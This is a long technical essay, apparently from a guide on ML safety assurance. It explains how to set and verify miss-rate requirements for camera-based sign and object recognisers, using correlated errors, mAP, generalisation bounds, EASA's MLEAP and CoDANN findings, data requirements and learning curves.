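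Both calculations assume that misses are independent, meaning that missing a sign in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose the fictional car has three usable frames and needs to recognise the stop sign in at least one. Its detector misses the sign in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all three frames is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which just meets the limit. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector has the same score per frame but misses a given sign in either all three frames or none, so the probability is 10%, a hundred times the limit.

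Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a few persistent misses can greatly increase the share of signs a detector fails on. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of signs, perhaps because they are faded, and misses the rest independently in 9.1% of frames. Its miss rate per frame is still 10%, but it now fails on about 1.07% of signs. A longer approach hardly helps, because the detector misses the same 1% of signs in every frame.

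This can change which algorithm a team should choose. A detector that misses 5% of frames has a better frame score than one that misses 10%, but if its misses persist across frames, it will also miss 5% of signs. If the other detector's misses are independent, it would miss one-fiftieth as many signs.

Salay and colleagues recognise the problem. They argue that errors from rain or snow may be independent from one frame to the next, while errors from the reflective surface of a particular car will recur in every frame. They concede that their example fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were of this kind, the detector would miss at least 1 in 1,000 for the whole approach, ten times the bound they calculated.

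Pai also concedes that consecutive images of the same sign are not independent, but defends assuming independence because the formula only sets the requirements, which testers must still verify on realistic, correlated images. This defence works only if testers check the limit per taxi operation as well as the limit per image. A network that misses 10% of signs in all 12 images meets the per-image limit exactly, but it misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the allowed rate. Pai's requirements include the limit per operation, which is the one that protects the aircraft. The per-image limit of 0.1 is better understood as a design target.

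A detector with a poor per-frame score can also perform acceptably if its misses are spread out. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision at a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short. A requirement should therefore limit misses per encounter, or consecutive misses, as well as misses per frame. Designers who have to start from a per-frame detection rate can at least assume a conservative one, as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does to allow for correlation over time.

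### Why mean average precision is not a safety requirement

Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision, or mAP. It combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between the two over many score thresholds:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the n-th threshold. The mean is then taken over the classes of object.

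A car, however, runs its detector at one threshold, so its safety doesn't depend on how the detector would have performed at the others. Averaging over classes also lets good results on parked cars make up for bad results on stop signs. Nor does the score reflect whether misses fall in consecutive frames, or which objects the detector missed. In an example from *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), an image contains four objects, and a detector that finds any two has a recall of 0.5, whether it misses the distant ones or the ones directly ahead. Two detectors with the same mAP can therefore cause very different numbers of crashes, so a limit on crashes can't be translated into a minimum mAP.

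The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, compared nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, another public driving data set. They gave each object a weight between 0 and 1:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Here κ_d is high if the object is near, κ_r if it is on course to pass close to the car, and κ_t if it will do so soon. Each falls to zero at a cut-off that the user chooses. Precision and recall were then recalculated with every object counted by its weight, and combined into a weighted AP. The resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 of 1,500 combinations of cut-offs when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the real object, and in 1,425 when it had to lie within 4 metres.

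At 4 metres, the detector REG1.6 beat SSNREG on ordinary AP by 0.889 to 0.886, but SSNREG led by 0.9293 to 0.9264 when the weights emphasised dangerous objects. These margins are tiny, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi took the example from the settings with the largest changes in rank. A different sample of roads could well undo the reversal. The two detectors that used only cameras ranked lowest on both measures.

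Other comparisons are mixed. *USC* (2022) found many unsafe detections that mAP did not reveal. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), however, the detector that did best on the standard metrics for KITTI also did best on the safety score, where its lead over one of its rivals was clearer.

*EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety-weighted score for object and lane detection together, but states that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. The linking argument uses a simpler measure, the share of frames in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead. This measure ignores every other object in the scene because only that miss contributes to the hazard. A team would need one such measure for each hazard, which is more work than reporting a single mAP, but each measure has a limit that can be traced back to a crash.

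### Recognition without a complete specification

A limit on missed pedestrians seems to require an exact definition of "pedestrian", which nobody has. If the correct label is unclear, errors can't be counted exactly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that specifying the correct output for every input is feasible only for the most trivial applications. Adding examples does not solve the problem. In the automated braking system of *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), variations in lighting or in a pedestrian's size or clothing can still lead to a violation of the safety requirement.

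Burton's reply is to specify less. The developers state assumptions about the input and guarantees about the output, and they allow a bounded share of deviations:

P(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability. For the fictional car, the assumptions might be that the sign stands on a listed road and is at least half visible from 80 metres. The guarantee is that the recogniser reports it in time to stop, and AC is 0.999. Nobody has to define a stop sign for every possible image. A guarantee can also limit the number of successive errors, which covers the problem of persistence.

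This moves some of the difficulty into the assumptions. Missing a sign that is 60% hidden by a branch no longer counts as a failure, but the car still has to stop for it. A team could meet almost any limit by excluding the hard cases, so it also has to show how the car handles them. Burton says the assumptions need their own argument, and points out that nobody can fully know how often each kind of input occurs on the road. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation.

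*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes attaching operating conditions, including the amount of sensor noise, to each performance limit. Testers could then evaluate the model separately in each part of the range of conditions.

Developers can also write precise requirements that cover only part of the task. For example, *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses formal logic to require that the boxes around each detected car overlap by at least 10% across three frames. A computer can check this without a definition of "car". But a detector that never reports a car also satisfies it, so such rules can only supplement a limit on misses. Pai mentions another approach, which uses human vision as the standard and requires the recogniser to tolerate image changes that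 do not affect human performance.

None of these replies resolves borderline cases, such as the person walking next to a bicycle. How much this matters depends on the class. Traffic regulations fix the shape, colour and wording of a stop sign, so the main open question for the fictional car is how much of a sign must be visible. For pedestrians, uncertainty about what counts as one could easily exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000, in which case a team should report how often its annotators disagreed.

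### Separate limits for separate conditions

Suppose the fictional car misses 15 signs in 1,000 in heavy rain and 0.2 in 1,000 otherwise, and 5% of its encounters occur in heavy rain. Overall it misses 0.94 in 1,000 and meets its limit. In a city where 20% of encounters occur in heavy rain, the same recogniser misses about 3.2 in 1,000. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a similar effect with YOLO on a public driving data set. Estimating failures separately for each situation revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single global estimate did not show.

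It is less clear whether each condition should have the same limit. The budget of Salay and colleagues allows a recogniser to perform badly in a rare condition if the total risk stays low. This can be reasonable, but it relies on a good estimate of how rare the condition is. It also means that if the condition is heavy rain, for example, the people on the road in heavy rain bear most of the risk. A uniform limit avoids both problems, though it may exclude an algorithm for performing badly in a condition that the car almost never meets.

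Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, take a uniform limit as given and test whether a detector that meets it in one condition also meets it in another. They follow ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. It requires developers to evaluate triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as rain, that can set off hazardous behaviour. Their lidar detector combines four PointPillars networks and rejects detections that are too uncertain. Their target limits the average share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts. They set the rejection threshold in one condition and keep it unchanged in the other, moving between near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and the KITTI and nuScenes datasets.

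With a limit of 1%, the move from nuScenes to KITTI was the only one where the target clearly failed to carry over in every repetition, and this happened for one of the two measures of uncertainty. With a looser, exploratory limit of 10%, the target also failed to carry over to far objects and to rain in most repetitions. In one comparison, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard score for how well the detector separates right from wrong detections improved slightly between the same two conditions, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a team relying on that score would not have noticed the increase in wrong detections.

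These results depend on treating each frame as independent evidence. Patel and Jung say this is not justified because neighbouring frames show the same objects. When they counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, all favourable and at the 10% limit. The data sets contain too few recordings to show that the detector meets the 1% limit in any condition. For now, the work supports the need to test a target separately in each condition more strongly than it supports the claim that this detector fails in rain.

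Where a threshold did meet the 1% limit in a new condition, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections, so the motion planner would not have received those detections of real cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, tested under the same conditions, that sets the minimum share of real cars whose detections must reach the planner.

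## Whether the algorithm can learn the task: what theory supports

Once the fictional car's team has a limit for each condition, it must argue that its algorithm can meet that limit on signs that were not in its training data. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a model fitted to examples also works on new ones, can help a team explain why an algorithm should generalise at all, and it sometimes gives an upper bound on the error.

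### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Training data alone do not determine how to classify a new image. Four pixels, each black or white, can form 16 different images. Suppose the training set contains 12 of these, each labelled "sign" or "no sign". There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the other four, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. An algorithm that classifies those four images must therefore favour some labellings over others for reasons that do not come from the data. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias.

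The same example proves a small version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert (1996) set out in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Each unseen image is a sign in eight of the 16 labellings. If every labelling is equally likely, any algorithm will classify two of the four unseen images correctly on average, which is no better than a coin toss.

A team can therefore call an algorithm suitable only for a named task, and success on other tasks counts only as far as they resemble this one. Some algorithms can still be better than others at recognising stop signs. Almost all possible labellings of camera images look like random noise, where changing one pixel can turn a sign into something else, but a real stop sign is still a stop sign two pixels further left. An algorithm whose inductive bias fits this fact can do far better than a coin toss, and a team can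 show this by testing it.

An algorithm's inductive bias is a better justification to record in the development log than its past success. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image, which is reasonable for stop signs. Developers often also add mirrored copies of the training images, which builds in the assumption that an object and its mirror image belong to the same class. This is fine for pedestrians but wrong for "turn left" and "turn right" signs. If the log lists these assumptions and explains why each holds for the task, a reviewer can dispute them one by one.

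The universal approximation theorem shows that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. Developers sometimes cite it as proof that a network can learn any task, but it only rebuts the objection that no neural network could do the job. It doesn't give a usable figure for how many units a stop-sign recogniser needs, or guarantee that training will find the right weights.

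### Bias, variance and the evidence EASA wants

In EASA's objectives, "bias" has its other meaning, the error left by a model family that is too simple. Suppose a team trains the same algorithm on many samples of data and gives every resulting model the same image, for which the correct score is 1. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (score − 1)² = (average score − 1)² + variance of the scores

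A model family's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Errors in the labels would add a third part. Reducing bias often increases variance, and vice versa. For example, suppose the correct score for a half-hidden stop sign is 1. A simple model family that gives it 0.6 in every training run has a squared bias of 0.16 and no variance, so its total error is 0.16. A more flexible family that gives it 1 in eight training runs out of ten and 0 in the other two has a squared bias of only 0.04 but a variance of 0.16, so its total error is higher, at 0.20.

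If the car reports a sign whenever the score exceeds 0.5, the simple family detects this sign every time, while the flexible family misses it in two of ten training runs. The simple family's bias is harmless here because it never pushes the score below the threshold. A team should therefore measure how much the misses, as well as the loss, vary between training runs.

A team can do the repeated training runs that EASA suggests with k-fold sampling, which leaves out a different part of the data each time, or bootstrapping, which draws random resamples. EASA describes regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, as a typical way to avoid high variance in complex models with little data. Applicants should also analyse the errors that remain on the training data. If most of them involve tilted signs, for example, the team has found a systematic weakness that an average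 would not show.

The number of parameters is a poor substitute for these measurements. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-off*, found that test error can rise as a model grows, peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) also reports mixed results on detector size, from a study of dents in aircraft fuselages. It is the final report of the MLEAP project, which Airbus Protect and two partners carried out for the agency. A small YOLOv5 detector found 64.3% of the dents in the test photographs. The small, medium and large versions of its successor, YOLOv8, found 84.9%, 82.1% and 79.7%. All three were larger than the YOLOv5 detector and did much better, but the smallest of the three found the most dents.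 Differences of a few points could easily come from chance in training, so EASA's request for repeated runs makes sense.

### A bound for a finite set of models

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, calculated from its error on the training data. The simplest one takes three steps to derive and assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new data. Let H be the set of models the algorithm could produce and |H| their number. The true error R(h) of a model h is its probability of being wrong on a new example. Its training error R̂(h) is the share of the n training examples it gets wrong.

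1. Pick one model before looking at the data. Its training error is an average of n independent results, each 0 or 1. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Training picks a model after looking at the data, so the first step does not cover the trained model. However, the probability that any model in H has a gap larger than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, |H| e^(−2nε²).
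3. Set this sum equal to δ, the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Because this holds for all the models at once, it also holds for the trained model, however the algorithm arrived at it.

A computer usually stores a parameter in 32 bits, so a model with p parameters is one of at most 2^(32p). With one million independent training examples and δ = 0.05, the margin over the training error is:

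| Parameters | Margin | Examples needed for a margin of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 11 billion |
| 7 million | 8.8 | 78 trillion |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a margin of 8.8 gives no information about it. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. The small YOLOv5 detector has about 7.5 million parameters, so the bound is vacuous for a typical small detector. The margin for 1,000 parameters is informative, but it is still 105 times the fictional car's limit.

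A million video frames, at about 170 per encounter, would come from about 5,900 encounters, and frames from the same encounter are not independent. If the team counts encounters rather than frames, the margin for the 1,000-parameter model rises to 1.37, which is also vacuous.

The formula gives a looser bound than necessary for a model that makes no training errors. A model with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Repeating the second and third steps gives a bound of (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. With a million encounters, this is 0.022 for a model with 1,000 parameters. To get it below 0.001, the whole model would have to fit into about 1,400 bits, which is fewer than 45 parameters.

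Counting models more cleverly helps little. EASA's guidance gives a bound that uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a model family can label in every possible way:

√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For d = 1,000 and a million examples, this comes to 0.087.

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) explains why bounds that depend only on the model family and the number of training examples fail for large networks. When training images were given random labels, standard convolutional networks still learned all of them. A network trained this way can only guess on new images. Such a bound has to hold for random labels as well as correct ones, so it must be vacuous for these networks. A useful bound has to take account of what the algorithm learned from the actual data.

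### Compression and PAC-Bayes

A team can give larger shares of the risk δ to models with short descriptions, instead of giving every model in H an equal share. The team fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, and a model whose code is b bits long receives a fraction 2^(−b) of δ. The term ln|H| in the bound then becomes b ln 2. If a trained network with 7 million parameters compresses to 100,000 bits, its margin falls from 8.8 to 0.19. The bound applies to the compressed network, so the car would have to run that version.

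PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") cover a whole distribution of models. The team chooses a distribution P over the weights before training, and training produces another distribution, Q. In a common version, the margin is

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. It can stay small if many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, because Q can then be broad. But the guarantee concerns the average error of models drawn at random from Q. The car would normally run one fixed model, which may be worse than that average. Drawing new weights for every image would close this gap, but the car could then give different answers to the same image, and crash investigators would have to reconstruct which weights it used.

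*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applies this method to sorting images of handwritten digits into two groups. It reports an error bound of 16.1% for a randomised network whose test error was 3.4%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2019) combines PAC-Bayes with compression and reports an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would give an error of 99.9%.

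Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5% in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. When they used part of the training data to choose P and computed the bound on the rest, the bound fell to 40.9% for ImageNet and 1.4% for handwritten digits. This variant resembles a test on held-out data.

Even the 1.4% bound for neatly centred digits is 14 times the car's limit of 0.001, and the ImageNet bound is about 400 times the limit. The comparison is slightly unfair because the car's limit is per encounter and these bounds are per image. Pai's taxiing aircraft could tolerate a miss rate of 12.4% per image, so a bound of 1.4% would be ample. But that tolerance assumed that misses are independent, which a bound on the error per image cannot establish.

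A team can also make the set H smaller by taking a large network that someone else trained on other images, freezing it, and training only a final layer of 1,000 parameters on the car's data. Only that layer then counts towards |H|, so the margin is 0.105 again, or 0.053 if each parameter has 8 bits. This works only if nobody used the car's data to choose the frozen network. Freezing a network this way is one of the few cases where a bound could reasonably influence the choice of algorithm, though the recogniser would still have to be accurate enough.

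### What CoDANN and MLEAP found

EASA has studied generalisation bounds since 2019, when it began the CoDANN project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. They examined neural networks for safety-critical use, with a landing guidance system as the example, and concluded that bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA cites this conclusion in its guidance but still asks applicants for quantified bounds under objective LM-04. It acknowledges that tighter bounds may be developed, and in the meantime refers applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set.

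MLEAP calculated upper bounds on the gap between a network's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. It used six networks, with between about 570,000 and 22 million parameters, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 2.3. The measured gap was at most 0.4. Before training, the bounds for one of the convolutional networks ranged from 1.8 to 1,664, depending on the theorem. After training, the lowest bound for any of the six networks was 1.2.

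The researchers then designed a smaller convolutional network, with about 425,000 parameters, to reduce the bounds. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Together with the training loss of about 0.2, this guaranteed a loss below 1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 37%. This guarantee was still too weak to use, and accuracy on the test images fell from 91% to 89%.

They also applied four bounds to aviation tasks, including the detection of dents with YOLOv5 and a collision-avoidance system for drones:

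| Task | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dent detection | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The collision-avoidance network has only about 13,000 parameters, and it learns to reproduce existing lookup tables, so labelled examples are plentiful. A camera recogniser has neither advantage. EASA's MLEAP report estimates that tight bounds for deep networks would take more than a billion training examples.

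A small bound on the loss may also fail to limit the errors that matter. The collision-avoidance network estimates a cost for each manoeuvre, and the drone takes the one with the lowest cost. Two costs can differ by as little as 1%, and errors above 0.2% could then change the command. YOLOv5 has a similar problem. Its loss has no upper limit and adds together errors in position, confidence and class, so a bound on it would not give a miss rate.

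The bounds were also an unreliable guide to which network to choose. Before training, they were lowest for the smallest fully connected network, but one with eleven layers looked best when the researchers compared settings on the validation data. In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that chose the algorithm with the lowest bound might therefore choose a worse one.

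EASA's objective LM-14 requires the applicant to verify the promised bound on the test data, but a vacuous bound always passes. The MLEAP researchers noticed that their own figures met LM-14 without giving any real confidence in the models. EASA could prevent this by making applicants state in advance how small the bound must be. Galibert and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction gives each output a range or set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate.

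### When the road differs from the training data

All these bounds assume that the car will meet the same distribution of signs as the training set. The MLEAP researchers object that this doesn't hold in real life. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from the follow-up project with Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development.

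A small mismatch between the training data and real encounters is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Suppose 1 encounter in 500 involves a sign with a reflective coating that is absent from the training data. The bound does not cover those encounters, so the recogniser could miss every one. Even if it missed no other signs, the lowest miss rate the team could guarantee would be 0.002, twice the limit. To rely on a bound, the team would have to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters are unfamiliar.

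It is very hard to show that two sets of images come from the same distribution. EASA suggests statistical tests that compare the distribution of simple features, such as brightness or time of day, but concedes that these may be too shallow, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds. These tests can reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out at the level of 1 in 1,000.

Developers also deliberately create mismatches between the training set and conditions on the road. They over-represent rare situations so that the model learns them, and they add altered copies of images. The MLEAP researchers made five rotated or shifted copies of each Fashion-MNIST image, partly to see whether more data would improve the bounds. Counting these copies in n would shrink the margin in the simple bound by a factor of about 2.4, even though they are not independent examples and show no new items of clothing.

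This objection applies to tests as much as to theory, since a miss rate measured in summer may not hold in winter. The objection is a reason to restrict any guarantee to stated operating conditions and to monitor whether the car stays within them. Theory's bounds for large recognisers are also too loose, even when the distributions match.

The fictional car's team can use theory to explain why its algorithm's assumptions suit stop signs, and repeated training runs to show that the results are stable. It can't use theory to show that the recogniser misses at most 1 sign in 1,000. A reviewer should not count a vacuous bound against the algorithm, because failing to prove that a model generalises is not evidence that it doesn't. One of the MLEAP bounds was 1,664 for a network that classified about nine out of ten test images correctly. Choosing a 1,000-parameter model just for its tighter bound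 would be a mistake if it missed one sign in five during training. The evidence for the miss rate has to come from tests on encounters that were not used in building the recogniser.

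## How the algorithm and the data depend on each other

In Stage 3 of AMLAS, the team argues that its data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements, but it need not name the learning algorithm. In Stage 4, the team argues that its type of model is appropriate. Both arguments could sound reasonable even if the data and the model don't work together. For example, the team might have 5,000 stop-sign encounters, which could be enough to adapt an existing network, but plan to train a transformer from scratch, which could be a good choice with a hundred times as many.

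SCSC warns that data suitable for training one algorithm may not suit another. Its example is that a system can't learn to recognise human emotions from road-sign images. The tasks differ in that example, but the warning also applies to two model families that learn the same task.

### What counts as enough data

Paterson and colleagues ask the team to set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. How strict each requirement has to be depends on the algorithm.

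Data are relevant if they represent the conditions and equipment of the finished system. In the worked example, a recogniser for British roads, every image must resemble what the car's own camera would record, and every sign must be one found in the UK. The example images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that the UK doesn't use. SCSC suggests almost the opposite, that training a recogniser of British signs on signs from around the world might make it more robust. Each approach could be right for a different algorithm. A large network has room for many extra classes and may learn from them what signs have in common, while a small decision tree would waste some of its few tests on signs that aren't used in the UK.

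The German images also show most signs on the right of the road, while most British signs stand on the left. This difference should matter less to a convolutional network than to a transformer, which has to learn from examples that a sign means the same thing on either side. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but also reverse the word "STOP".

Completeness means that the data cover the operating conditions. Paterson and colleagues list six features with three or four levels each: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. They want samples of every viable combination, of which there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728. Objective LM-16 in EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is to run tests that cover all pairs of operating parameters. If that means every pair of levels from two different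 features, there are only 183 pairs to cover here.

A nearest-prototype method compares whole images, so it probably needs an example close to each of the 1,728 combinations. A network that can recognise signs in fog and half-hidden signs may also recognise half-hidden signs in fog. If so, it would need far fewer examples. The team has to test this, and testing only pairs of conditions would miss a failure that occurs only when fog, dusk and an overhanging branch are combined.

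In the MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and tested tools for assessing both properties. No tool isolated even a subset of those factors, and every tool required expert analysis. The researchers concluded that the assessment depends on both the description of the operating conditions, which guides what data to collect, and feedback from the trained model, which then guides changes to the data. If they are right, a team can't finish its argument about the data until it has trained a model on them.

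Accuracy covers errors in recording and labelling. Suppose 2% of the training labels are wrong, at random. A method that copies the label of the single nearest example will be wrong about 2% of the time, even if it always finds a perfect match. That is twenty times the fictional car's limit of 1 in 1,000. A method that takes a majority vote among the five nearest examples is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are, which happens about once in 13,000 cases, so the same labels are good enough for it. The vote doesn't help if the errors are systematic, for example because all the annotators skipped signs that were more than half hidden. A large network can memorise wrong labels, so it may need cleaner labels or a training method that stops it from fitting every example.

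Paterson and colleagues require balanced data, with equal numbers of samples for each sign in the British highway code. Their example data contained too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merged these into one class. They also discarded some of the many speed-limit signs. After the merge, the recogniser can no longer tell a deer sign from a wild horse sign, which is fine if the car responds to both in the same way.

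A rare class harms some algorithms more than others. If a decision tree must keep at least 100 training images in every final branch, and only 40 images show a stop sign, then stop signs can never be the majority in any branch and the tree will never identify one. A network whose loss function gives those 40 images extra weight can learn to detect stop signs, though the weighting adds no new views of the sign. However, Galibert and colleagues tried two approaches to imbalance on the drone collision-avoidance network and saw no clear improvement in generalisation.

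Imbalance can also hide a model's failure to learn. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) compares four transformer-based models on ChestMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. All four had an accuracy of about 95%, probably because a large share of the labels were negative. Their AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, was between 0.48 and 0.58, and guessing gives 0.5.

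### Learning curves

A team can measure how much data an algorithm needs by drawing a learning curve, which plots the error against the number of training examples. The team trains the same algorithm on larger and larger subsets of the development data and tests each model on the same held-out encounters. Because the result depends on which examples happen to be in the subset, the team should repeat each size several times and average. It then fits a formula to the points. A common one is a power law:

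E(n) = a + b n^(−c)

Here n is the number of training examples and E(n) is the expected error. The error that would remain with unlimited data is a, while b sets the size of the part that more data can remove and c sets how quickly that part shrinks. A least-squares fit finds the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the measured points.

Suppose the fictional car's team has 64,000 encounters for training and compares a neural network with a random forest. It measures these miss rates per 1,000 encounters:

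| Training encounters | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| 16,000 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 64,000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Each row has four times as much data as the row above. The network improves by 8, then 4, then 2. If its improvements keep halving, the remaining ones (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) add up to 2, so its curve flattens at 0.4. The forest improves by 2, then 1, then 0.5, and on the same assumption its curve flattens at 2.0. In the formula, c is 0.5 for both, and a is 0.4 for the network and 2.0 for the forest.

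The limit is 1 miss per 1,000. With 16,000 encounters, the forest performs clearly better than the network, so a team that compared the two with that much data would choose the algorithm that can never meet the limit. The network can meet it, but only with about 711,000 encounters. If the car passes a stop sign every 10 kilometres, collecting the missing 647,000 encounters would take about 6.5 million kilometres of driving.

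These conclusions are sensitive to small changes in the number of misses. If the team tests on 10,000 encounters, a rate of 2.4 per 1,000 means 24 misses, and chance alone could easily make it 30. The last point would then be 3.0, and a curve through the network's last three points would flatten at about 2.2 instead of 0.4, making a suitable algorithm look unsuitable.

Real curves may not follow the formula either. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, collected learning curves for a range of algorithms on 265 data sets. About 14% of the curves were significantly "ill-behaved", meaning that error sometimes rose with more data or that the improvements did not steadily diminish. Some peaked and recovered, some got worse and stayed worse, and some dropped suddenly after a long flat stretch. The share varied greatly by algorithm:

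| Algorithm | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% |
| Simple neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The data were tables rather than images, so the percentages may not hold for camera recognisers. They do suggest that smooth extrapolation is safer for a forest than for a network, but the network is the one that needs extrapolating in the example. Yan and colleagues also note that fitted curves often predict the best algorithm no better than picking whichever is ahead at the largest size measured. They also warn about leakage. A team predicting how much data it needs must compute any preprocessing, such as the average brightness it subtracts from each image, from the training subset alone, because it can't yet have the data it is asking about.

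*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews the literature and concludes that there is no universal formula for learning curves. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes curves whose exponent c changes once the data set passes a certain size, and says that predicting a curve's final level from its early part still needs work. A fitted curve is therefore a good basis for deciding whether to collect more data, but poor evidence that a future model will meet a limit.

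### When the curve flattens too high

When a curve flattens above the limit, the cause may be the algorithm, the labels or the sensor. Comparing model families helps to tell these causes apart. In the example, the network and the forest learned from the same images and labels, but the network's curve flattens much lower. The forest's floor of 2.0 must therefore come from the forest itself or from the features the developers computed for it. If several very different families all flattened at about 2.0, the team should suspect the data.

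Errors in the test labels can create such a floor. If annotators marked a stop sign that wasn't there in 2 of every 1,000 test encounters, a perfect recogniser would appear to miss 2 signs in 1,000. The team can check this with little effort by asking another annotator to look at every miss.

To check whether the sensor is the problem, the team can ask people to find the sign in the images that the model failed on. If they can't, a different algorithm probably can't either. The people need to see each image at the resolution the model processed, because many detectors shrink images first. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away covers about 16 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide image if the camera has a 60-degree field of view, but only about 5 pixels if the detector shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels. A sharper camera would then change very little, so the team would have to choose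 an algorithm that accepts larger images and check that the car's processor can still keep up.

### Transformers and small data sets

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image Is Worth 16×16 Words* (2021). According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), they built versions with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters and pretrained them on ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (about 14 million) and Google's private JFT-300M (about 300 million). They then trained the models further on smaller tasks. ResNet, a standard convolutional network, performed better when the pretraining set was small, but *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that the transformer overtook it as the set grew. The usual explanation is that transformers have a weaker inductive bias.

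Touvron and colleagues soon disputed that transformers need so much data. They trained their DeiT models, which had 5 to 86 million parameters, partly by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. The teacher was a convolutional network with 84 million parameters. So the transformers needed fewer images, but they also needed a good convolutional network, whose errors they could inherit.

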